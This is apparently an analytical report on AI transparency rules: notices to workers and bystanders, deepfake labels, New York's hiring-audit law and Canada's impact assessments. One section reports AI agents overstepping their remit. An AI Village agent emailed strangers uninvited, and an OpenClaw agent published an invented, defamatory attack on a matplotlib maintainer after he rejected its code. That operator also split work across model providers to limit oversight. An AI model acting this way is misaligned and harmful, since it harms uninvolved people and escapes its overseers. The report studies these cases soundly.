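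The word "primarily" lets employers avoid the law's requirements, much as "solely" does in the GDPR. If a manager regards the software as one source among several, the employer sends no notice, and the employee may never learn that software was involved. The law partly makes up for this once a case begins. If someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and the penalty is $500 per violation.

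SB 947 gives unions no separate right to information, but it lets them waive the law in a collective agreement that protects members from algorithmic management in some other way. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center calls California's new laws a breakthrough because employers had "literally no rules of the road" (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*). This is a slight exaggeration, because California's rules against discrimination by algorithmic management systems have applied since October 2025 (CDF Labor Law, 2026, *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger*).

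### Layoffs attributed to AI

A few states require employers to disclose when AI replaces workers. California already required 60 days' notice before an employer laid off 50 or more people within 30 days at a site with at least 75. Another law signed on 30 September, SB 951, adds to this notice if AI or other automation caused the layoff "in whole or in substantial part". The employer must then state at the top that the notice is for a technology displacement, and list the number, occupations and locations of the jobs lost for this reason, the tasks it will automate and the type of system responsible (GovBuddy, *SB 951*, 2026). The state will publish summaries. The law sets no starting date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, although *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) gives July.

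An earlier version would also have required notice when an employer permanently stopped hiring for a job because of AI, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. The final law only calls for a state study of the matter. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both SB 947 and SB 951 because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

New York's experience suggests that such notices may reveal little. Since 2025, the state has asked employers to disclose whether a layoff is related to AI, and in the following year no notice cited it. Giella suggests that either AI is not driving layoffs there or employers aren't reporting it accurately. The second seems more likely, because a national count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray and Christmas attributes 142,393 job cuts in 2026 to AI, about a fifth of the total. That count may be too high, though, because companies may prefer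 to publicly blame AI rather than poor sales. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, thinks the New York form needs clear guidance on what counts as an AI-related layoff and whether employers have to answer.

Connecticut has had a similar rule since October 2026. New York's legislature has also passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects hiring and business practices, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The bill's sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it in late August. Giella also describes a bill in Congress, introduced by one senator from each party, that would require private employers and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor when AI leads to layoffs. The information would go into a public report.

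## What can bystanders learn about AI systems that watch, depict or contact them?

Most legal rights to an explanation apply only when there has been a decision about a person. A borrower can ask why the bank refused her, and a courier can ask why the platform suspended his account. A bystander has faced no such decision, so these rights don't entitle him to an explanation, even if a system has scanned his face, put it in a fake video or written to him.

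Bystanders depend heavily on notice at the time, such as a sign, a label or a line in an email. For example, a shop's camera might compare every face at the door with a list of suspected shoplifters. A woman whom a guard stops after a match has a decision to contest, but a woman who doesn't match walks on without knowing that the software checked her. The GDPR's right to a copy of personal data doesn't depend on a decision, so in theory she can still ask what the shop recorded. But she has to know about the camera, and the shop has to find her in the footage. It may need the time, the place and a photograph, so she would have to give the shop more data to learn what it already has. By then the shop may have deleted the footage, which protects her privacy but leaves her nothing to inspect.

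### Signs for cameras that read faces

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) of the AI Act has required deployers of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation systems to inform everyone exposed to these systems, whether or not anyone makes a decision about them. They must do so at the latest when the exposure begins. Emotion recognition infers feelings or intentions from people's faces, voices or other bodily data, and biometric categorisation uses such data to sort people into groups, for instance by age. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of an exhibition that sorts visitors into age groups by their faces and puts a notice at every entrance to the room.

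Article 50(3) does not mention systems that work out who somebody is. It requires a shop to tell a woman that it is estimating her age, but not that it is checking her against a list of suspects. Article 50(1), on systems that interact with people, doesn't cover that check either, because the guidelines treat a face-recognition gate as collecting data passively. The Act's separate duty to tell people about decisions made with high-risk systems could cover people the shop turns away, but not before December 2027.

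For now, bystanders are owed most of this information under the GDPR. An organisation that films people must tell them who it is and why it is filming. In December 2025 the CJEU applied this to ticket inspectors with body cameras in Stockholm. It held that the transport company must inform passengers at the time of filming, and that a warning sign can give the main points if the rest is easy to find elsewhere. By contrast, an Article 50(3) notice need only state that the system is operating, so a visitor could learn that a camera is estimating her age without learning why.

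Police are largely exempt from the duty to tell people about emotion recognition and categorisation. According to the European Commission, permission under the general rules on police powers is enough for this exemption, but the other duties in Article 50 can be lifted only by a law that authorises undisclosed use.

The United States has no federal law that requires a shop to put up a sign, although New York City requires one and Illinois requires written consent. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, set out a fuller model in its 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The chain had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, wrongly flagged customers and discouraged staff from mentioning the system. The settlement banned it from using the technology for five years. After that, it would have had to post a clear notice in its shops and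 notify each person it added to the watchlist and anyone it acted against because of a match. Only the posted notice would have reached an ordinary passer-by. Rite Aid closed its last shops in 2025, so the arrangement will not be tested in practice.

Signs don't help when an officer carries the camera. US immigration officers use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to photograph people's faces and search government databases for a match. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025. According to an internal Department of Homeland Security document that the site later published, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of US citizens. The person being scanned can see the phone but not the name the app returns. In January 2026, 404 Media reported court testimony that the app had misidentified the same woman twice. Someone whom officers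 scan and release has no court case in which to learn of such an error.

### The light on a pair of glasses

Smart glasses let a private person wear a camera on their face. Meta's Ray-Ban glasses show a small white light while they record. When the first version came out in 2021, the Irish and Italian data-protection authorities complained that they had not seen thorough field tests of whether the light effectively notified people that they were being recorded.

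Bystanders may not notice the light on camera glasses. In *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff and colleagues tested whether people notice a similar light beside a laptop's webcam. While working on the screen, 45 per cent noticed it, and 5 per cent did while doing a task on paper in front of the laptop. A new on-screen warning raised these figures to 93 and 59 per cent. The study did not involve glasses, but a pedestrian who passes the wearer for a few seconds is probably less likely to notice a light than someone sitting in front of it.

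Wearers can also disable the light. In October 2025, 404 Media reported on a hobbyist who charged customers about $60 to do this. Even a working light shows only that the glasses are recording, not whether software is identifying the people being filmed. In 2024, two Harvard students used a pair with a face-search engine and other software to look up strangers' names and home addresses.

The AI Act adds little for bystanders recorded by someone's wearable device, because it exempts deployers who use AI for purely personal purposes. The GDPR has a similar exemption, but the CJEU reads it narrowly. In 2014 the court refused to apply it to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. A wearer who records strangers could therefore owe them notice, though few are likely to know this.

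### Labels on fake images are for the viewer

Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires deployers to disclose that deepfakes are artificial. Deepfakes are images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered and that falsely appear authentic. People must be able to see or hear the label without special tools, but the article does not require the deployer to tell the person shown. If a company uses a teacher's face in a correctly labelled advertisement, her pupils may see the advertisement and its label before she knows about it.

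A person shown in a deepfake may have a better claim under data-protection law. According to the guidelines, a deepfake of an identifiable living person involves her personal data, so a company that uses the data must have a legal basis and give her information about the use. If the company took her picture from the internet, it would normally have a month to inform her. It could argue that doing so would take disproportionate effort, or rely on freedom of expression. Someone who makes a deepfake to deceive will not inform her at all.

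According to the European Commission, the AI Act's exemption for personal use covers people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and post them on social media, so they don't have to label them. Other laws, such as those on defamation and image rights, still apply. The provider of the tool must embed a machine-readable mark in the image, but this mark shows only that AI made or altered it. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. This protects satirists from exposure, but the person depicted cannot use the mark to find out who made the image.

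Written falsehoods are even harder to discover. The definition of a deepfake excludes text, and AI-written text needs a label only if it is published to inform the public on a matter of public interest, unless it has had human review and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This rule doesn't cover a chatbot's private answers. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself and got the false answer that he had murdered two of his children. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint for him in 2025. Holmen found the falsehood only because he asked, and he can't know whether a neighbour or an employer had asked before him.

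A platform could notify the people shown, but it would first have to recognise them. Since October 2025, YouTube has let some video makers find out when their face appears in other people's AI-made videos, but they have to give YouTube an identity document and a video of their face. A service that did this for everyone would need a database of everyone's faces, and a bystander might reasonably prefer not to be in it.

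### Bans and takedowns for intimate images

For sexual images, lawmakers have gone further than labels. An amendment to the AI Act bans "nudifiers", systems meant for making sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. It also bans systems for making child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists the ban ninth among prohibited practices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records 423 votes in favour of the amending law, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) explains that the ban also covers general-purpose image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. It notes that regulators in the EU, Britain and Ireland had opened investigations into sexualised images of the kind that X's AI tool, Grok, had produced.

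Unlike a label, a ban on the tool can protect people who have never heard of it. But once an image exists, the victim still has to find it. This is also true in the United States, where the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes publishing such an image a crime. Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required platforms to remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request and try to remove identical copies. The request has to identify the image, so the victim must have seen it or heard about it. The platform does not have to tell her who posted it. The teacher in the advertisement could not use the Act, because it covers only intimate images.

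### A thank-you email to Rob Pike

On Christmas Day 2025, Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, received an email thanking him for his work. The sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5 Model", after an Anthropic AI model, and the email included the name and web address of a project called AI Village. It ended with a notice that he was interacting with an AI system and that the project publishes all such conversations by default. Pike posted that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry.

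In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025), a software developer, reconstructed how an agent from AI Village came to email Pike. Sage, a small non-profit, runs AI Village, where several AI agents have their own computers and email accounts and pursue goals that Sage sets. The goal that day was "Do random acts of kindness." Sage publishes the agents' activity, so Willison could work from the downloaded records. The agent found Pike's address with a trick that reveals the email address behind a contribution on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It then took about six minutes and several sessions to fill in the form and send the email. It had also sent thank-you emails to two other well-known programmers that morning.

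In one two-week period, agents in the project sent charities and games journalists about 300 emails, most of which contained errors, although many went to addresses that the agents had made up. After complaints, Sage told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails. Its co-creator Adam Binksmith admitted that it should probably have done this earlier.

Pike therefore had nearly everything a bystander could want to know, either in the email or within easy reach, but this did not spare him the unwanted email. Willison objected that Sage let software contact strangers without human review, and no disclosure in the message could fix that. The information did help people know whom to complain to afterwards, though some blamed Anthropic, which had no part in the project. An email that names the model prominently and mentions the operator only further down can misdirect complaints.

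### An article about Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026 a GitHub account named MJ Rathbun proposed a change to its code, and Shambaugh rejected it. In his reply, quoted in heise online's *WTF*, he wrote that the account's own website identified it as an AI agent and that the task was for human contributors. Matplotlib's maintainers had set the task aside to give newcomers practice.

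The agent then published an article of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. He recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that it had searched his past contributions and personal information, and had presented invented details as facts. The agent later apologised but kept proposing code to other projects. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its article. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh.

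Shambaugh knew from the start that he was dealing with an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers. He did not know which model it used, who had set it up or what instructions it had, so he had to ask publicly for the operator to contact him. With a reader's help, he collected the agent's public activity on GitHub and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the article eight hours in. This suggests that no human was typing, but it cannot show whether somebody had ordered the attack.

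The operator eventually came forward anonymously. In the account Shambaugh published, the operator described a "social experiment" and denied having ordered or read the article. The operator also mentioned in it switching between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator's replies were typically five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's instruction file included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Don't be an asshole" and described the agent as a "scientific programming God".

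None of this can be verified, and the agent could edit the file itself. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human only pretended to be an agent. He thinks the answer matters little to the person attacked. But it does affect the remedy. If the operator ordered the article, the problem is a person using a new tool to harass someone. If not, an agent with fairly ordinary instructions did something nobody asked for, and other people running similar agents need to know about it.

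| What the person could find out | Rob Pike | Scott Shambaugh |
|---|---|---|
| That it was an AI system | Yes, from the email | Yes, from the agent's website |
| Model | Named in the email | Several, according to the operator, who did not say which one wrote the article |
| Operator | Sage, through the project named in the email | Never publicly identified |
| Instructions | The day's goal, published by Sage | A file from the operator, impossible to verify |
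| Record of actions | Detailed public logs | Public activity on GitHub only |

### What agents have to disclose, and what they do disclose

Both episodes happened before Article 50(1) of the AI Act took effect in August 2026. The article requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The guidelines apply this requirement to agents that write to strangers. A provider that cannot predict whom its agent will interact with must build the agent to identify itself as AI wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a human. A label at the top of an email is enough, but a notice only in the terms and conditions is not.

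The European Commission also expects agents to disclose on whose behalf they are acting, which would have answered Shambaugh's main question. But Article 50(1) mentions only the fact of interacting with an AI system, so a provider could argue that the Commission has added a duty. A blog post attacking someone is also probably not an "interaction" with that person, although a GitHub comment addressed to them would be. Free software is not exempt from Article 50, but people who run an agent on their own computer can usually change its instructions, including any about disclosure.

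The best survey of what agents disclose, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), predates these rules. It examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent tells users or third parties by default that it is AI. Suppliers of agents for businesses generally left disclosure to their customers. The survey did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may identify themselves even though their documentation doesn't mention it. It also doesn't cover OpenClaw, which spread in the weeks after the survey's cutoff date.

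Agents that visit websites can identify themselves by technical means. Seven of the 30 agents published stable identifying details that a website can check, while six imitated the traffic of a person using an ordinary browser. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify that they come from it. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says that website operators can no longer tell human visitors from legitimate agents or from bots that copy content. Only websites receive these identifying signals, so a person who gets an email or reads an article about herself doesn't see them.

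### Identifiers and activity records

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose a more general solution, which is to give an identifier to each instance of a system, such as a single agent working on a task. They compare this to aviation, where an identifier picks out a particular Boeing 747 and leads to information about other aircraft of the same type. Someone who encountered the agent could look up, for instance, whether it has a safety certificate and whom to contact to have it shut down. They consider identifiers most useful for systems with large effects on the world, such as those that make payments or contact people.

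The identifier could work like a car's number plate, which any pedestrian can note down but only the authorities can link to a home address. Shambaugh would then have seen the type of agent and a way to reach its operator, and a court could have learned the operator's name even if he could not. He might also have learned which models were involved, and so which developers' rules on treating third parties applied.

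An identifier leads to somebody who can answer questions, but it doesn't show what the agent did. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) therefore also considers activity logs, which record an agent's inputs, outputs and actions. An outsider used Sage's logs to work out within a day how the agent had found Pike's address. In Shambaugh's case, a full log would have shown whether the operator ordered the article. But because the operator had switched between companies, only the operator could have kept such a log, and an operator who had ordered an attack would have had good reason to delete it.

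Logs also threaten privacy. An agent that manages someone's correspondence handles that person's secrets and those of everyone who writes to them, so a complete log would expose other bystanders. Chan and his colleagues warn that collecting such records could also concentrate power among those who hold them. Operators who can be traced face risks too. Shambaugh found clues to his operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

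Some companies object to AI agents having to identify themselves at all. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself. Perplexity argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch web pages for someone, and that websites should not be able to block an assistant acting for a user. This argument has some merit when an agent only reads a page, since a shop that recognised agents could block them to stop customers comparing prices. It is much weaker when an agent writes to or about a stranger, because the stranger is then the one harmed if the agent is not identified.

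Evasion is harder to prevent. Someone who wants an agent to harass people can run a freely available model on a home computer and leave out the identifier. Shambaugh wants rules on identification, traceable ownership and operators' liability, and wants platforms to enforce them. Chan and his colleagues likewise look to the companies whose services agents need, since these could refuse agents without an identifier. GitHub could do this, but it would have to recognise agents that pretend to be human. The surest way would be to make every human user prove that they are human, but then the people the rule was meant to protect would have to identify themselves too.

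## Do the required notices reach people, and do they help?

Many of the newer notice rules have no track record yet because they took effect only recently or are not yet in force. New York City's older rule on hiring tools took effect in July 2023, and researchers have since searched employers' websites for the documents it requires. Other researchers have sent requests under the GDPR and counted the answers, or tested how people behave when they know that software will judge them.

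### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, ranks or classifies job applicants, or employees up for promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for differences in its results by sex and by race or ethnicity, and must post a summary of the audit on its website. It must also tell applicants that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Applicants can ask for a different process, but the employer does not have to provide one unless another law requires it, for instance because of a disability.

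The auditor reports the results as impact ratios. If a tool passes 60 of 200 men and 27 of 100 women, the selection rates are 30 and 27 per cent, and the impact ratio for women is 27 divided by 30, or 0.9. (For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.) Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests a problem. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with that law, though the employer may be breaking others.

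For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for employers' audits and notices in autumn 2023, as a job seeker might. They searched the websites of 391 employers and the employers' pages on two job sites, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers that had jobs open in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Students who found nothing had often clicked through 17 or more pages.

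These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, and two that use the same software can reach opposite answers. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

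An employer that posts nothing may therefore have no such tool, consider its tool exempt, or email its notices. It may also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, have put the documents where nobody finds them, or have an audit it prefers not to publish. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders, including applicants who find no notice, cannot tell the lawful reasons from the unlawful ones.

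Job seekers probably see the better audit results. Of the 386 impact ratios that the researchers collected from published audits, only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad audit. By the researchers' estimate, fines under Local Law 144 come to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit, in which a bad ratio would be evidence, can cost far more.

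A longer search found few additional employers. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for hundreds of hours over more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. Nearly all of these companies use software to manage applications, though the law does not always cover such software. The researchers knew of no public list kept by the city, and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so readers could no longer compare the two.

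Gerchick and colleagues also found that many tools could fail the four-fifths rule, depending on the sex or race of applicants who did not state it. Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so the women's pass rate is 0.84 of the men's. It also passes 10 of 40 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 40 are women, the tool passes 52 of 140 women, and the ratio falls to 0.74, below four-fifths.

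The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the findings, the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The agency relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the staff's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the agency. It has agreed to most of the recommended changes, including better handling of complaints.

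### Asking for one's own data

People who get no notice can still use their right of access under the GDPR, and most organisations reply. According to the literature review in *Let My Data Go* (2026), a study of data brokers, between 55 and 93 per cent responded in earlier studies of popular websites and businesses. The replies are often incomplete. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (Pöhn and Gruschka, 2025) examined replies from major online services and found none that met every GDPR requirement.

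Explanations of automated decisions are harder to get than copies of data. When Norwegian researchers approached 15 consumer companies around 2020, none explained its algorithms. Dexe, Franke and colleagues (2022) recount this result in *Explaining automated decision-making*, along with their own earlier test in Sweden, where no home insurer fully explained how it set premiums. They could rarely show that an insurer had broken the law, because the GDPR's wording was so open to interpretation. They then had customers of 26 insurers in five countries ask the same question, and again found omissions in the answers.

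Customers in Germany had similar trouble. In spring 2021, twelve people asked eleven household insurers whether software made decisions about them and by what logic. None had used their right to this information before, and several spent minutes searching the insurer's website for the address to write to. Nine insurers answered within about a month, one took more than four months, and one never answered. The customer of the insurer that never answered phoned after two months and learned that no employee read the email address the company gave for data protection. Two insurers cited trade secrets. Another gave two customers different answers to the same question. The most useful reply listed the factors behind the premium with their weights, so the customer could see what would lower it.

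All these insurance tests predate the CJEU's ruling of February 2025 that people have a right to an explanation, so a customer who asked today might learn more. The tests also involve customers, whom a company can easily identify and wants to keep. People without an account have a harder time. In *Let My Data Go*, researchers identified themselves only by an IP address, the number a device uses on the internet, and every company refused their requests because it could not verify who was asking. A passer-by filmed by a shop's camera would have the same difficulty.

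Workers know more about what an organisation holds on them, which helps them judge its reply. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) describes data requests by five people who had worked for the outsourcing companies Teleperformance and Sama. Each first listed the data they knew the company had collected during their daily work, so they could spot what was missing from the reply. The requests took persistence. One form did not let them ask for access and a portable copy of their data at the same time, and it was linked to an address that accepted no replies. Where a company withheld data, the researchers followed up as many as three times.

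Few people make access requests. In a survey of 400 people for *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025), a study of access requests to Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, nearly 72 per cent already knew of the right, but far fewer had used it. Those who had used it gave reasons such as finding a song they had once listened to and keeping a backup. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy laws, cites interviews in which some large companies reported fewer than 100 requests a year. A supermarket chain that got so few would have little reason to prepare good answers about its hiring tool, and even if it answered every request perfectly, almost all its applicants would remain uninformed.

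### How many people know that a system judged them?

*Transparency in the datafied workplace* (Rigotti, Alves Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey on this question. The survey, conducted in November 2023, covered 4,024 people in the EU and four other European countries who had encountered AI in recruitment or at work. Of these, 45.7 per cent recalled being told about it, 27.2 per cent said nobody had told them, and the rest could not remember.

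Job applicants were much less likely than workers to recall being told. About 22 per cent of people who had encountered AI only in recruitment recalled it, compared with 54 per cent of those who had encountered it only at work, as calculated from the survey's tables. (The paper's figure of 14 per cent for recruitment is the proportion of applicants among the people who were told.) One possible reason for the gap is that an employer has many occasions to inform its staff but may send an applicant only two emails.

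Respondents who had been told something could say what it was:

| Information | Share of those who recalled being told |
|---|---|
| Why the organisation used the tool | 70.7% |
| How it would use their personal data | 60.5% |
| How it used the tool | 47.7% |
| That they could ask for clarification | 23.0% |
| That they could object to processing without human involvement | 18.7% |

Even among people who got a notice, fewer than one in four learned that they could ask anything further. The figures probably make employers look more transparent than they are, because the survey could include only people who knew they had encountered AI. Someone whom a hiring tool rejected without any notice would not have qualified. The sample was also young and well educated, and an applicant who clicked past a notice may have forgotten it and answered that there was none.

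The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, reports the same problem from the employers' side. Its *Recruitment rewired* found employers using software to make hiring decisions without meaningful human involvement and without all the safeguards required by law, and concluded that they must do more to inform candidates. In focus groups the ICO mentions in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), job seekers did not always know how employers were using AI.

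### What applicants do with a notice

Local Law 144 relies on informed applicants avoiding employers with biased tools, which would give employers a reason to choose fairer ones. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the audit reports they found explained enough to help applicants decide which employers to avoid. An applicant who reads that the impact ratio for her group is 0.83 still doesn't know whether the tool will treat her fairly, and she may need the job even if it won't.

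A notice can, however, change how people present themselves. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran twelve studies with 13,342 people in total. In a pilot on Upwork, a freelancing website, they advertised two identical jobs for an event planner. One advertisement said that an AI would assess the applications, and the other said that a human would. Applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), and the average was 4.41 for the AI and 4.02 for the human. The researchers could not assign freelancers to the two jobs entirely at random, so this result would be weak on its own.

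The controlled experiments support the same conclusion. In one experiment, 1,138 people rated how analytically they approach tasks. The average was 5.42 out of 7 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI. These shifts are small but can matter near a cut-off. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27 per cent of the participants would have qualified under AI assessment but not under human assessment.

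Goergen and colleagues trace the effect to a belief that AI values analysis over intuition and feeling. When they asked people to write down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, the difference between AI and human assessment disappeared. Telling people that a human would make the final decision, as many employers do, reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

The belief may be false for any particular tool. If the supermarket's tool rewards signs of patience with customers, an applicant who reads only that "we use AI in recruitment" may cut the paragraph about calming an angry customer and write about spreadsheets instead. The notice would then lower his score and leave the supermarket knowing less about him. A notice that named what the tool assesses, as New York requires, should reduce such guessing, though it also makes gaming easier if the criteria are poor.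 Applicants also guess when they are told nothing. Goergen and colleagues also surveyed 1,421 applicants who had taken a recruitment company's game-based test. The company had not said who or what assessed them, but most suspected an algorithm, and those who suspected it more strongly reported adapting their behaviour slightly more.

The Upwork pilot showed no sign that the notice discouraged people from applying. After exclusions, the AI-assessed job had 148 applicants and the other had 130. But the researchers had themselves invited the freelancers and did not set out to measure withdrawal, so the pilot can't show how a notice affects applications in general.

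A different risk with explanations given after a decision is that they satisfy people without informing them. Dexe and colleagues discuss a 2018 experiment in which people judged different styles of explanation for automated decisions. Participants considered an explanation more just if it showed how much each factor had counted, or what change would have altered the result, than if it compared them with a similar earlier case. These judgments measure how fair a decision seems, and an unfair decision can come with an appealing explanation. According to psychological research from 1998 that Dexe and colleagues also cite, most everyday explanations are shallow and people accept them anyway.

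### Better notices or stronger authorities?

Bad drafting and weak enforcement explain much of what went wrong in New York, and a legislature could correct both. It could require employers to file their audits in a central register, in a standard format, and to keep old audits, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. It could define the tools by what they do, so that employers no longer decide whether the law applies to them. It could also require the notice on the application form, where applicants would see it without searching.

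Even a well-designed notice would give the rejected applicant little to act on. New York's audits compare sexes and ethnic groups, so they would not reveal that the supermarket's tool marks down people with gaps in their work history due to illness.

In the doctoral thesis *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI*, Söderlund (2025) compares what the GDPR, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, offer to individuals and to the authorities that enforce these laws. Söderlund accepts that disclosure to individuals remains relevant but finds individuals' rights insufficient on their own, and so puts more weight on disclosure to authorities. Authorities can see far more of a system, so they are better placed to establish whether it is lawful. Söderlund adds that relying on them works only if they have enough resources, take enforcement seriously and are independent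 of political and industry pressure.

The Comptroller's review supports both the argument and its conditions. The 32 audits were public, though students had struggled to find documents of this kind. Trained staff who read them closely found at least 17 possible violations, so the same disclosure was much more useful to an expert reader than to a job seeker. But the city agency, nominally also an expert reader, found only one possible violation. Disclosure to an authority achieves little if the authority does not examine it properly. According to Wright and colleagues, Local Law 144 also gave the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative.

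An authority that waits for complaints also depends on what individuals know. The Dutch fine against Uber began with complaints from drivers, who could easily tell that their accounts had stopped working. Rejected applicants can't tell that software rejected them, because the rejection looks like any other. For them, the most valuable notice may be a short one that names the tool and the authority to complain to, and leaves the test results to people who can interpret them. That would not help bystanders who never receive a notice, such as someone whose face a camera has checked without a match. They depend on an authority that inspects systems before anyone complains.

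## What do impact assessments and public registers tell the people affected?

An impact assessment studies whom an AI system may harm. It normally comes before launch, so it can consider people who will never receive a notice, such as passers-by scanned by a camera. A public register lets outsiders find out later that the system exists. The organisation that runs or sells the system writes both the assessment and the register entry, and outsiders often see only a summary.

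### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government has one of the oldest compulsory schemes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that a department uses to make an administrative decision "or a related assessment" about a client, so it includes a tool that only scores benefit claims for an official to decide. It does not bind companies, such as supermarkets. A later revision, summarised in the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, extended it to departments' own hiring and performance management.

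The department fills in an online form, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The most heavily weighted risk questions concern the data (55 points) and the effects on people's rights, health, finances and so on (52 points). The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system on one of four levels:

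| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points can deduct 15 per cent from a tool's risk score. Suppose a benefits tool scores 90 out of 169, or 53 per cent, which is Level III. With 62 mitigation points, the department can cut the score to 76.5, or 45 per cent, which moves the tool down to Level II.

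A system's impact level determines the department's duties. At Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision, while at Levels I and II the system may decide alone. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires outside experts to review systems at Level II and above. The law firm Osler lists further duties that can depend on the level, including staff training, contingency plans and approval by the department's most senior official or the Treasury Board. Some duties apply at every level, such as giving people a way to challenge decisions.

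Two features of the scoring favour the department. First, questions about consultation carry only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that consults nobody can still earn 87 per cent of the points and get the full deduction. Second, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. For a mitigation question, this means a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. For a risk question, however, a department that hasn't looked into a danger gets the same score as one that has looked and found little.

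The department completes the form at the start of the design phase and again before launch. It must publish the final version on the government's Open Government Portal, in English and French, and update it when the system changes. It must also publish the peer review, or at least a summary of it, before launch.

### What a visa applicant could learn

Canada's immigration department has published an assessment of software that sorts visitor visa applications from people outside the country. The department developed the software partly from its officers' past decisions and rated it Level II. The software identifies routine applications and automatically approves the applicants' eligibility. An officer still checks the applicants for security and other grounds of exclusion. Officers decide the remaining applications in full. According to the department, the software never refuses anyone or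 recommends a refusal.

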